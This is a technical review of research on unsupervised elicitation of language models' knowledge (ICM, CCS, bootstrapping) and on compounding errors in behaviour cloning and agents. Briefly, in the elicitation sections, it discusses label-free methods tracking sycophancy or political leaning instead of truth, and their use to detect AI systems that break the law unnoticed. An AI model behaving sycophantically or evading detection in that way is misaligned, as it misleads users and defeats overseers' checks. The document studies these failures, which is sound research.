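Some apparent successes are hard to interpret. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) applied ICM to moral judgements. With each of four models, ICM's labels matched at least 81% of crowdsourced answers about everyday conduct. This shows that pretrained models represent common moral opinion, but not whether ICM would find the right answer where common opinion is wrong. Another test measures how consistently a model affirms that various groups have various rights. ICM's error rate was 4.1%, against 12% for the pretrained models alone, but marking every statement true would have given a perfect score.

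### How much of this needs ICM?

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues asked which ingredients of ICM matter. They left out the explicit search for mutual predictability and tested simpler ingredients alone and in combination:

- Random examples: put a few examples with random labels in the prompt, which shows the model what the task looks like. On Alpaca, a single one came within a point of using correctly labelled examples. On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, four of them raised accuracy by about 10 and 13 points over a prompt without examples.
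- Consistency: where several answers to one problem conflict, mark at most the most confident one true. Fine-tuning on the model's first guesses after this correction almost matched correct labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, but not on TruthfulQA.
- Bootstrapping: put the model's own predictions in the prompt as labelled examples, predict again, and repeat. This is self-training without changing the model's weights. On GSM8K, prompts with random labels levelled off at about 61% and prompts with correct labels at about 68%, and it took two rounds of bootstrapping to make much difference.
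- Confidence: bootstrap only from the most confident predictions. This helped on TruthfulQA in the first round and made little difference otherwise.

So much of ICM's success on these tasks doesn't require ICM. The pretrained models could already nearly do the tasks, but a poor prompt made them look less capable. Wen and colleagues' prompts also ended in a stray space, which made Llama's answers worse and probably made the gain from ICM look larger.

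The TruthfulQA result has a more serious flaw, because its consistency check used information from the answer key. The check required two answers to the same question to get the same label if their correct labels matched, and different labels if they didn't. One obviously false answer could therefore determine the labels of all the other answers to that question, so the 90.9% may be too high.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the published code and settings that the original researchers confirmed, the accuracy of its labels on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before ICM had labelled all 256 examples. Other researchers told them of similar problems. ICM was also slow, because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples with the larger Llama model took hours, while bootstrapping labelled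 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

The simple label-free methods fell behind training on correct labels when more data were available. When the training data grew more than tenfold, to the full GSM8K and Alpaca training sets, accuracy with correct labels rose by about 10 points. The simple methods gained less, usually nothing, and some fell to 50% to 55%. The study did not test ICM at that size.

### Coherent labellings that are false

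A set of labels can be perfectly coherent and still answer the wrong question. Take 1,000 claims by politicians, half of them true, with truth unrelated to whether a claim leans left or right. One possible labelling marks every left-leaning claim true and every right-leaning claim false. Suppose that, after seeing the other labels, the model gives each of these labels a probability of 0.95. It is less sure of the facts, so under the correct labelling it gives each label only 0.70. The difference in mutual predictability is

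$$1{,}000 \times (\ln 0.95 - \ln 0.70) \approx 305$$

in favour of the false labelling, before multiplying by $\alpha$. More claims only increase its lead. Logical checks don't help much either, because "the tax cut created jobs" and "the tax cut created no jobs" usually lean in opposite directions, so leaning obeys the same rule about negation as truth does.

Instead of political leaning, a model might label answers by whether they sound confident, or by whether they agree with what the person asking seems to believe. The second is especially worrying because language models already tend to agree with users, which is called sycophancy.

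*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defends the premise. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under the pretrained model, and shows that ICM optimises a close variant of this. On their account, pretraining supplies the missing supervision. A conspiracy theory may be internally consistent, but it conflicts with much of the pretraining data, so it should get a low joint probability.

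One experiment also gives some evidence that comparing answers helps. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to groups of about five related maths problems, as well as solutions that were deliberately wrong but convincing. A very small model gave the wrong solutions higher probabilities when it scored solutions one at a time. The honest solutions scored higher when the measure was how much the solutions in a group helped predict one another. But GPT-5 wrote the wrong solutions on request, so the result may not hold for ordinary mistakes.

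The defence works against falsehoods that clash with the training data, but it's much weaker against political leaning or popular misconceptions, which are common throughout those data. An example from Qiu and colleagues also shows that the most coherent answers aren't necessarily the most accurate. In an imaginary population, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% use it on neither. They split evenly between mustard and another sauce for burgers and, independently, between ketchup and another sauce for fries. Mayonnaise for both is the most probable pair of answers, at 30%, against 17.5% for mustard and ketchup. But mustard and ketchup are each right for 35% of people, against 30% for mayonnaise, so choosing them gives more correct answers on average.

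### Three stress tests

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests bootstrapping, CCS and several other probes on data that are less convenient than the usual benchmarks. Some of these probes rely on easy-to-hard generalization. The paper doesn't test ICM or any method that fine-tunes the model, so bootstrapping is the closest stand-in for ICM.

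Irrelevant features seem to reduce accuracy more when they are more prominent to the model. In one test, each maths problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution. When the prompt attributed one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding odd punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its verb tense usually changed it by less than 2.

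The problem in the political example above also occurred with real data. Canavan and colleagues used a set of fact-checked statements in which truth was unrelated to political leaning. The prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but nearly every method's labels matched political leaning better than truth. The exception was a group of methods that combined many probes. But even these methods failed on a set of news comments. When the prompt asked which comments were sexually explicit, the methods' labels matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

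**Unbalanced data.** Someone looking for rare misconduct will have mostly innocent examples, which should be a problem for CCS in particular. If every claim in the training set is true, all the "Yes" texts are true and all the "No" texts are false. Subtracting each group's average then removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between the two words.

Canavan and colleagues tested this with sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. They measured how often a method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where 0.5 is chance. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method scored above 0.75 except the probe trained on an easier task, which doesn't use these examples. That probe scored 0.87 with the larger Llama model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. On maths, training only on correct solutions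 hurt CCS, as expected, but training only on incorrect ones didn't, which the argument about averages can't explain.

**Questions without a correct answer.** The last dataset mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and middling scores to the opinions. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues calculated

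$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)},$$

where $G$ is the set of scores on maths and $X$ is an equal mixture of the scores on maths and politics. The measure is 50% if the two kinds of question get identical scores, and approaches 100% if all the political scores cluster around the average maths score. Every label-free or easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, including some that were good at the maths. If both kinds have the same average, this means that the political scores were spread at least four fifths as widely as the maths scores. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the work, the researchers add that bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers correct.

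No method did reliably well on all three tests. Combining many probes, or using easy labelled examples to choose among them, sometimes helped. Some of the data were artificial, especially the mixture of maths and politics. A stronger model might represent truth more prominently, but it might also do so for a professor's opinion, so we can't assume that scale alone will make these methods reliable.

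### Why nobody may notice a failure

A labelled test set would reveal such mistakes, but unsupervised elicitation is most useful when people don't know the answers and so can't make one. The developer can still see the coherence score, but in the political example the false labelling scores higher, so the search would appear to be going well.

Finding the best point to stop can require correct answers, as it can with weak-to-strong students. In one of Qiu and colleagues' experiments, a small model repeatedly revised its answers to maths problems in light of its other answers. Average accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds, but accuracy in each run's best round, typically about halfway through, averaged 46%.

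Success on GSM8K gives little reassurance, since GSM8K has none of the three difficulties. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using these methods to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. A developer couldn't test the method on those violations, and might learn that it had failed only after serious harm.

A few trusted labels would expose some failures. If political leaning has nothing to do with truth, labelling claims by leaning will be right on only about half of the checked claims. But trusted labels from well-informed people won't expose a model that labels each claim by what those people believe. The model will be wrong where they are mistaken, and their tests will contain the same mistakes. Shrivastava and colleagues name false human beliefs that are consistent and prominent as a reason not to expect their simple methods to bring out superhuman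 knowledge.

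## Why sequential decisions break the i.i.d. assumption

Now suppose the answers are reliable. A skilled driver records many drives, with the right steering and braking at every moment, and a program learns a policy from the recordings by ordinary supervised learning. This approach, called behaviour cloning, can produce a program that agrees with the driver on 99% of held-out frames but still drives off the road. Four problems can cause this, and they need different remedies.

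### Consecutive frames are not separate examples

A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 1,000 frames in 100 seconds, and most of them look almost exactly like the one before. If a program's errors on frames $k$ steps apart have correlation $r^k$, then $n$ frames are worth about

$$n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

independent ones for measuring its accuracy. With $r = 0.98$, the 1,000 frames are worth about 10. The margin of error, 4.3 points for 1,000 independent examples, grows to about 43.

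The similarity between neighbouring frames also makes a random split into training and test data unreliable. Frame 500 may be in the training set and frame 501 in the test set, so a program that merely memorised its training frames would score well. Holding out whole drives for testing solves this, and recording more drives makes up for the lost precision. The program's own actions don't cause the problem, since it would also arise with video filmed by a passenger in the back seat.

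### The policy determines its own inputs

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, identify the reason the i.i.d. assumption fails as the policy's influence on its own later inputs. For example, a program that learns to drive from a careful driver's recordings sees few frames that show how to get back from the edge of the road. When it steers slightly wrong, it drifts towards the edge, where it makes more errors because the view is unfamiliar, and these take it further off course.

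*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a program that learned to steer in a video game by matching screen images to a person's steering. The program failed three or four times per lap, and no amount of extra training data of the same kind fixed this. Neither a poor model nor overfitting was the cause, since a simple linear rule was adequate for the task and the error on held-out images was close to the training error. More recordings of good driving give a better estimate of the error rate in the expert's state distribution, but the program's own steering leads it into a different distribution of states.

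### Training changes the distribution

A fixed policy has a fixed state distribution, so a developer can run it on many separate drives and treat each drive as one i.i.d. example. The usual guarantees for test scores then apply to whole drives.

Training a policy changes which states it visits. Suppose a driving program drifts towards the right-hand verge, and an instructor supplies the correct steering for those states. After retraining, the program keeps to its lane, reaches the next bend at a higher speed and runs wide on the left. The instructor's data came from the states the old policy visited. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the goal is a policy with a low loss on the states it produces itself, and that a developer can usually sample those states only by running the policy.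 Because the states depend on the policy, the optimisation problem is non-convex (it may have misleading local optima) even when the loss is convex for every single state.

Pure behaviour cloning trains on a fixed set of recordings, so its training distribution never changes, but that distribution differs from the one the learned policy encounters when it acts. Interactive methods such as DAgger collect new data after each round of training, so their training distribution changes as the policy does.

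### Causal confusion

A cloned policy may also learn to rely on traces of past actions. Suppose a driver switches between braking and not braking about once every ten seconds, or every 100 frames. The rule "do what you did one frame ago" then agrees with the driver on about 99% of frames, and is wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking. On the road, a program that follows this rule and starts with the brake off will never brake.

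de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a camera image that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A program can achieve a low training error by braking whenever the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking and not a reason for it. Covering up the dashboard removes information and improves the driving.

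Researchers tested the effect of adding the previous action to the input in several games and simulated control tasks, for instance as a small number in the corner of the screen. In Pong, the added number lowered the error on held-out demonstrations but also lowered the score in actual play. They also cite a driving simulation in which some programs saw the car's recent path and others didn't. Those that did predicted the expert's actions better, but they covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

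Their remedy is to train one network that works with any subset of its inputs, then identify the subset that causes the expert's actions by trying the resulting policies or asking the expert about selected states. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses only the tendency to copy the previous action, which it calls the copycat problem, and needs no interaction during training.

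Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the causal diagnosis. In the experiments they examined, the learner could observe every relevant variable, so no hidden variable distorted the relation between states and actions. With unlimited data covering every situation and a flexible enough model, cloning would recover the expert's policy. They attribute the failure to a severe mismatch between the states the expert visits and those the learner visits, made worse by feedback from the learner's own actions. They accept the causal account when the expert acts on something the learner can't observe.

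The braking example suggests why ordinary amounts of data may not be enough even when nothing is hidden. The red light that explains the driver's decision is visible in the image, but it improves the prediction on only 1% of frames, so training does little to make the program use it. On both accounts, the error on held-out demonstrations won't reveal the problem. The problem has also persisted in robotics. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the spoken or written instruction. It finds that the only general remedy has been to ask the expert again, which is expensive, and that each case has otherwise needed its own fix.

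### How one slip can cost all the remaining steps

Ross and Bagnell's theorem puts a limit on the damage. Let each step have a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ over $T$ steps. Let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's average error rate in the expert's states, counting any action that differs from the expert's as an error. If $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy, then

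$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

With i.i.d. inputs, $T$ predictions would produce only $T\varepsilon$ errors on average. The extra factor of $T$ comes from what may follow an error:

1. Let the learner and the expert start in the same state and face the same chance events. They stay in the same states for as long as the learner picks the expert's action every time.
2. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the learner's error rate at step $t$ in the expert's states. The chance that it first departs from the expert at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$.
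3. After that, the learner may be in states the expert never reaches, where a low $\varepsilon$ guarantees nothing. At worst, it pays a cost of 1 at every step from $t$ to $T$, which makes $T - t + 1$ in total.
4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most $\sum_t \varepsilon_t (T-t+1)$. This is no more than $T\sum_t \varepsilon_t$, which equals $T^2\varepsilon$.

If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum in the last line is $\varepsilon T(T+1)/2$, or about half of $T^2\varepsilon$. The sum gets close to $T^2\varepsilon$ only if the errors come early.

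*Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (Janson, 2024) gives such a case. We can picture it as a junction above a cliff. At the first step, the expert turns onto a mountain road and earns a reward of 1 at each of the remaining $T-1$ steps. With probability $T\varepsilon$, the learner takes the wrong turn, goes over the edge and earns nothing. It never errs on the road, so its error rate averaged over the expert's $T$ states is $\varepsilon$. With $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it has a 10% chance of losing 99 points, an expected loss of 9.9. The theorem's upper bound is 10, while the expected number of errors under the i.i.d. assumption is 0.1. Even if there were a path back up, the demonstrations wouldn't show it, because the expert never goes over the edge.

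The theorem's limit is for the worst case and is often uninformative on long tasks. The total cost can't exceed $T$, so the limit is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/T$. For a twenty-minute drive with 12,000 steering decisions, the program would have to average less than one error per drive. Bagnell therefore suggests reading $T$ as an effective horizon, the time over which one mistake can keep causing others. If the program always returns to normal driving within 50 steps, an error rate of 0.001 means about 12 mistakes, which affect at most about 600 of the 12,000 steps.

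Spencer and colleagues distinguish three situations:

- In the easy one, the learner's model can represent the expert's policy. With enough data, $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, and the extra factor of $T$ has nothing to multiply.
- In the hard one, the model can't represent the policy exactly, and the expert never visits some of the states to which errors lead. Quadratic growth is then unavoidable in the worst case unless the learner can go back to the expert.
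- In the "Goldilocks" situation, the model is again imperfect, but the expert occasionally visits every state. If the learner is in no state more than $C$ times as often as the expert, the extra cost is at most $CuT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action costs if the expert takes over afterwards.

They found that the usual research benchmarks were all easy in this sense, and that plain behaviour cloning did very well on them. Good benchmark results were thus weak evidence that the problem had gone away. (The theorem counts wrong actions, and some other training losses avoid the quadratic growth under suitable conditions.)

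### When each answer depends on the one before

Matti Kääriäinen showed in 2006 that errors can also accumulate at a quadratic rate without any cliff. His example is a sequence prediction problem, which a light switch can illustrate. At each step, a program observes whether someone has flipped the switch and combines this with the switch's previous position to report whether the light is on. During training, it receives the correct previous position and misreads 1% of the observations. In use, it has to rely on its own previous answer instead of the correct position.

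One misreading now makes every later answer wrong, until a second misreading happens to put things right. If $q_t$ is the chance that the answer at step $t$ is wrong, then

$$q_t = (1-\varepsilon)\,q_{t-1} + \varepsilon\,(1-q_{t-1}), \quad\text{so}\quad q_t = \tfrac12\bigl(1-(1-2\varepsilon)^t\bigr).$$

Adding up these chances over $T$ steps gives the expected number of mistakes:

$$\frac T2 - \frac{(1-2\varepsilon)-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}.$$

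With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the results are:

| Steps | Mistakes by i.i.d. counting | Expected mistakes | $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 475.5 | 10,000 |

The number of wrong answers at first grows roughly as $\varepsilon T^2/2$. It later approaches half of all answers, because new misreadings cancel old ones about as often as they introduce new errors. A reply to the blog post *What is the right form of modularity in structured prediction?* explains this and adds that, on some problems of this form, no method limited to the previous answer and the current input can do better. The post itself mentions the alternative of predicting each answer from all the inputs and ignoring earlier answers. Errors then don't spread, but each prediction becomes harder. For the light switch, the program would have to count every flip since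 the start.

### Must a long answer fail?

People often apply similar reasoning to language models. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.99, a 100-step answer is entirely right with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. For 1,000 steps, the probability is 0.004%. Yann LeCun argued along these lines in 2023, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states the assumptions: every step has the same accuracy regardless of the others, and the model never corrects an error. Even under these assumptions, the argument supports optimism as much as pessimism. If $p$ is the accuracy per step, the longest task that the model completes with probability $s$ has about $\ln s / \ln p$ steps. For a success rate of one half, raising the accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes this task ten times as long, from 69 steps to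 693.

It is doubtful that errors at different steps are independent, and the calculated success rate can be higher without that assumption. Suppose a model makes no errors on 90% of tasks and errs on 10% of steps in the rest, because it misunderstands something about them. Its average accuracy per step is 99%, but it completes 90% of the 100-step tasks without error, rather than the 37% expected if errors were independent. The calculation also depends on what counts as a step. Many different wordings of a proof are correct, so a token that differs from a reference solution often isn't an error.

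Errors can also make later errors more likely. This doesn't lower the chance of a flawless answer, because the effect begins only after the first error. But it makes recovery harder, so it matters for the assumption about repairs.

That assumption is false for current models, which often repair their own errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by AI agents that were browsing websites, editing documents and using desktop programs. The agents repaired 725 of them (52%) without help, often within a few steps. The share ranged from 46% to 66% for three models on desktop tasks and was 33% for GPT-5 on web tasks, where the records contained no screenshots and a repair may have been harder to confirm. If a model errs on 1% of steps and independently repairs 52% of its errors, it has a 62% chance of finishing 100 steps with no error left. Repairing 90%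 of its errors would raise that chance to 90%.

These calculations assume that all errors are equally easy to fix. An agent can delete text it typed into the wrong field, but it can't recall a payment. Success on a long task therefore depends on the rate of errors that the agent neither notices nor can undo, which may be far below the overall error rate.

### Errors in a language model's own context

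Pretraining a language model resembles behaviour cloning. At each position, the model receives text that a person wrote and learns to predict the next token. But when it writes an answer, it continues its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. In 2015, Ranzato and colleagues proposed using reinforcement learning to reduce it, so that a model trains on its own outputs and can learn to correct its mistakes.

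Sinha and colleagues measured a similar effect over many turns of a conversation. They gave models a long list of five-letter words, each with a number. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. If "apple" is 14 and "river" is −30, the correct totals are 14 and then −16. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of the first group tested, Qwen3-32B without written reasoning, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

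To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up ones that contained a chosen share of errors. To separate new mistakes from inherited ones, they counted an answer at turn 100 as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. With an entirely correct history, the largest models were almost perfect, so the length of the conversation wasn't their main problem. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models were no less prone to it, perhaps because they are better at continuing whatever pattern their context shows, including mistakes.

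Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer did not have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the text, and that removing their earlier reasoning from the conversation may have helped them treat each turn afresh. Deleting earlier turns also helped the models that didn't reason.

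Written reasoning also made much longer calculations possible within one turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could sum 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5 had a constant error rate and never corrected a mistake, this would imply about one error in 9,750 steps.

### What newer models do

Written reasoning doesn't protect models from every kind of error in their context. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems along with a wrong draft solution, and told them to check the draft before solving the problem. These are unweighted averages over four sets of competition mathematics problems, 60 problems in all:

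| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% |

The two strongest models lost two or three points, while the smaller open models lost far more. In a number puzzle where the researchers could compare the structure of solutions, the models' new attempts resembled the wrong draft more closely than attempts made without a draft did. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy on most tasks. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy fell from round to round.

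Earlier errors thus affected Qwen3 reasoning models in this task but not in the running-total task. This is probably because the models didn't need to examine their old answers to add numbers, whereas the instructions here made them examine a wrong solution to the problem they were solving.

In tasks with real actions, simple comparisons exaggerate how much earlier failures harm later performance. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-8B on simulated household tasks. The model completed 40.1% of tasks when its history contained no failed actions, but only 6.7% when failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text. Hard tasks could explain much of this gap, because they cause both more failed actions and more failures overall. The researchers therefore paused runs partway through and inserted failed actions that changed nothing in the simulated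 house. This lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than inserting neutral text of the same length, a real effect but much smaller than the raw gap of 33 points.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that some small models repeat an action that has just failed, much as the copycat driver repeats its last action. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that models rarely pointed out an error in their own reasoning but often did so when the identical sentence was labeled as coming from a user or a tool. They often reached the right answer without mentioning the error, so changing the label led them to point out more errors but did not make their final answers more accurate.

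Even if old errors cause new ones, deleting them from an agent's history can make its later decisions worse, because the record of an error may be the agent's only evidence that something in the world still needs fixing. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. The models took over a planning task in which an earlier agent had entered a wrong value, and the researchers measured what share of the next few open entries they got right. A note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value raised this share to 66%, compared with 51% for a note without useful content. Rewriting the history so that the agent seemed to have entered the correct value, while the wrong one remained in place, lowered the share from 50% to 44%.

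A second experiment used simulated apps and varied both the history and the state of the world. After an agent had changed a database, the models saw a message saying either that the change had succeeded or that it had failed. When the change was still in place, the success message raised the rate of completed tasks from 38% to 49%. When the researchers had secretly undone the change, the same message lowered the rate from 45% to 28%.

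## Copying a good expert: when errors compound and what further questions buy

Ross and Bagnell's bound of $T^2\varepsilon$ on the extra cost of behaviour cloning takes the error rate $\varepsilon$ as given, but a developer controls that rate only indirectly, by deciding how many demonstrations to record. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) therefore studied how many demonstrations a task of a given length requires, and found that, under certain conditions, a long task requires no more than a short one.

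### Two correct estimates that don't fit together

Suppose a whole drive is worth a total reward of 1, however many steps it has. A developer has 1,000 recorded drives and a model that can represent 1,000 different policies, one of which is the expert's. Ordinary learning theory then gives an upper bound of about 1% on the error rate per step, with 95% confidence. The older analysis multiplies this by the number of steps, $T$, to bound the lost reward. At $T = 100$ the bound is 0.99, so it can't rule out that the learner loses almost all the reward.

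Neither estimate can be improved in general, but they have different worst cases. An error rate of 0.1% can go undetected in 1,000 recordings if all the mistakes fall in the same rare drives, such as the one in a thousand that takes place in snow, but then the learner fails on only one drive in a thousand. To lose $T$ times as much, it would have to make each mistake in a different drive, and each mistake would have to ruin the drive. But then 10% of 100-step drives would contain a mistake, so the policy would disagree with the expert in about 100 of the 1,000 recordings, and a learner that fits its recordings would have rejected it.

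The useful quantity is therefore the share of drives on which the learner departs from the expert at least once. If a policy matches a deterministic expert on all 1,000 recordings, that share is at most $\ln(1{,}000/0.05)/1{,}000$, or about 1%, however long the drives are. The learner can lose at most the value of those drives, so the bound on its loss falls from 0.99 to 0.01.

The learner had a 10% chance of a wrong turn at the junction above the cliff, even though its average error rate was low. But every recording includes the junction, so a learner with a few hundred recordings would have plenty of evidence about which way to turn.

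### The log-loss theorem and its premises

Foster and colleagues prove their main result for behaviour cloning with log loss, which is also the usual loss in language model pretraining. For $n$ demonstrations, the learner picks the policy $\pi$ that minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln \pi(a_t^i \mid x_t^i),$$

where $a_t^i$ is the expert's action in state $x_t^i$. The argument has five steps:

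1. The logarithms for one demonstration add up to the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's whole sequence of actions. Minimising log loss therefore selects the policy that makes the complete demonstrations most likely.
2. Standard results then limit how far the learner's trajectories can differ from the expert's. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of a trajectory under the two policies, the sum of $(\sqrt p - \sqrt q)^2$ over all trajectories is at most $2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ with probability $1-\delta$. Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the model can represent.
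3. Let $\rho$ be the chance that the learner departs from a deterministic expert at least once in an attempt. It is at most four times the sum in step 2.
4. This chance is the same in the learner's attempts as in the expert's, because the two follow the same path until the first departure. The older analysis lost a factor of $T$ in moving from the expert's states to the learner's, and this step avoids that loss.
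5. Without a departure, the learner earns what the expert earns. With one, it loses at most $R$, the largest total reward for an attempt.

The expected loss of reward is then at most

$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

In the driving example this is 8.5%, which is looser than the 1% above but doesn't require the learner to match every recording exactly. The horizon doesn't appear in the formula, although it can return if one of the premises fails:

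- The model can represent the expert's policy.
- All steps share the same parameters, as when one network handles the whole drive. If every step had its own separately trained policy, $\ln|\Pi|$ would grow in proportion to $T$.
- The total reward has a fixed maximum. If each step can earn up to 1, then $R = T$ and the loss grows linearly with the horizon, though still not quadratically.
- The expert always acts the same way in the same state. With an expert who sometimes varies, the error shrinks with $\sqrt n$ instead of $n$. If each step can also earn up to 1, the number of demonstrations may have to grow with $T^2$ after all, and being able to question the expert doesn't change this.

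Log loss is less essential, because counting wrong actions also works if training removes every mistake on the recordings. If a few mistakes remain, the factor of $T$ can return, whereas log loss still works when training is slightly imperfect.

### Tests with 50 to 500 steps

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on two tasks that they could lengthen without making them harder: making a simulated two-legged figure walk (Walker2d) and shooting down enemies in an Atari game (BeamRider). Each expert was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Each learner had the same design as its expert, so it could represent the expert, but it started with new random weights. Attempts lasted between 50 and 500 steps, and the researchers rescaled the rewards so that the expert always averaged 1.

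For a given number of demonstrations, the gap between learner and expert hardly changed as the horizon grew in Walker2d. In BeamRider it shrank a little, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more examples.

The gap did grow in two other tasks, slightly for a simulated car that had to change lanes to avoid obstacles, and more clearly for a small language model that had to close a series of brackets in the right order. Longer bracket sequences also need a more complicated policy, which would explain the growth without contradicting the theorem. Consistent with this, the size of the expert networks' weights, which is only a rough measure of complexity, rose with the horizon, much more for brackets than for the car.

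### An expert that the model can't represent

These experiments were designed to satisfy the assumption about representation. A small network that learns from a large one, or a robot that sees less than its human teacher, may not satisfy it.

A made-up example shows how log loss can then favour the worse policy. Suppose 1% of drives take place in snow and the learner chooses between two policies. Policy A copies the expert perfectly except in snow, where it gives each of the expert's actions a probability of only 0.1. Policy B copies the expert perfectly, even in snow, except at one junction on every drive, where it gives the expert's choice a probability of 0.2. On a 100-step drive, A's average log loss is $0.01 \times 100 \times \ln 10$, or 2.3, and B's is $\ln 5$, or 1.6. The learner therefore chooses B, even though B departs from the expert on 80% of drives and A on only about 1%. On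 10-step drives, A's loss would be only 0.23, and the learner would choose A. More data wouldn't change the choice in either case.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem in general, measuring the distance between learner and expert by the same sum over trajectories as in step 2 above. Even with unlimited data, log loss can return a policy about $T$ times as far from the expert as the best one available. If the model can give zero probability to something the expert does, this ratio has no upper limit. The lost reward grows roughly with the square root of the distance, so a distance 100 times as large allows about ten times as much lost reward.

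The demonstrations contain enough information to do better. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a method that compares policies on whole trajectories gets within a constant factor of the best policy. But it has to search for a policy and that policy's strongest rival at the same time, which is impractical for large models. They also prove that summing a separate loss for each step can't avoid the factor of $T$ in the worst case. Their example involves an extremely small mismatch between model and expert, so it doesn't settle how badly such methods do when the mismatch is larger.

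Rohatgi and colleagues show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can stop the factor from growing with $T$ for a simplified kind of language model. If there are only two possible tokens, an efficient algorithm can divide the factor by any fixed number, but its running time rises steeply as that number grows.

### When actions are continuous

A steering angle can take any value in a range, so a learner almost never matches the expert's angle exactly. It departs from the expert on every drive, so the log-loss argument no longer helps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example in which a learner estimates a smooth function from $n$ exact samples. The learner's typical error can be as low as $1/n$, but its chance of being exactly right is zero.

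They prove that small errors can then grow exponentially even in a stable system, where disturbances die out both under the expert's control and without any control. In their main result, the error in use over $T$ steps can be about $1.05^T$ times the error on the expert's own states, up to a ceiling. That is a factor of about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

The proof uses two systems whose demonstrations look the same. The expert never drifts sideways in either system, so the demonstrations don't show how to respond to a drift. Let $k$ be the strength of the response. With one choice of the proof's parameters, each step multiplies the drift by $1.5 + k$ in system 1 and by $k - 0.875$ in system 2. The expert uses $k = -1.5$ in system 1 and $k = 0.875$ in system 2, which removes any drift in one step.

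The learner doesn't know which system it is in. The drift dies out in system 1 if $k$ is between −2.5 and −0.5, and in system 2 if $k$ is between −0.125 and 1.875, so no single value makes it die out in both. With the best compromise, $k = -0.3125$, the drift grows by 19% per step in either system, so a drift of 0.0001 becomes 0.54 after 50 steps.

Doing nothing would have been safe, because both systems damp drift on their own, but copying the expert's other movements cancels the damping in system 1. In a simulation of a similar system, plain behaviour cloning accumulated large errors, and random actions eventually did better than every learned policy.

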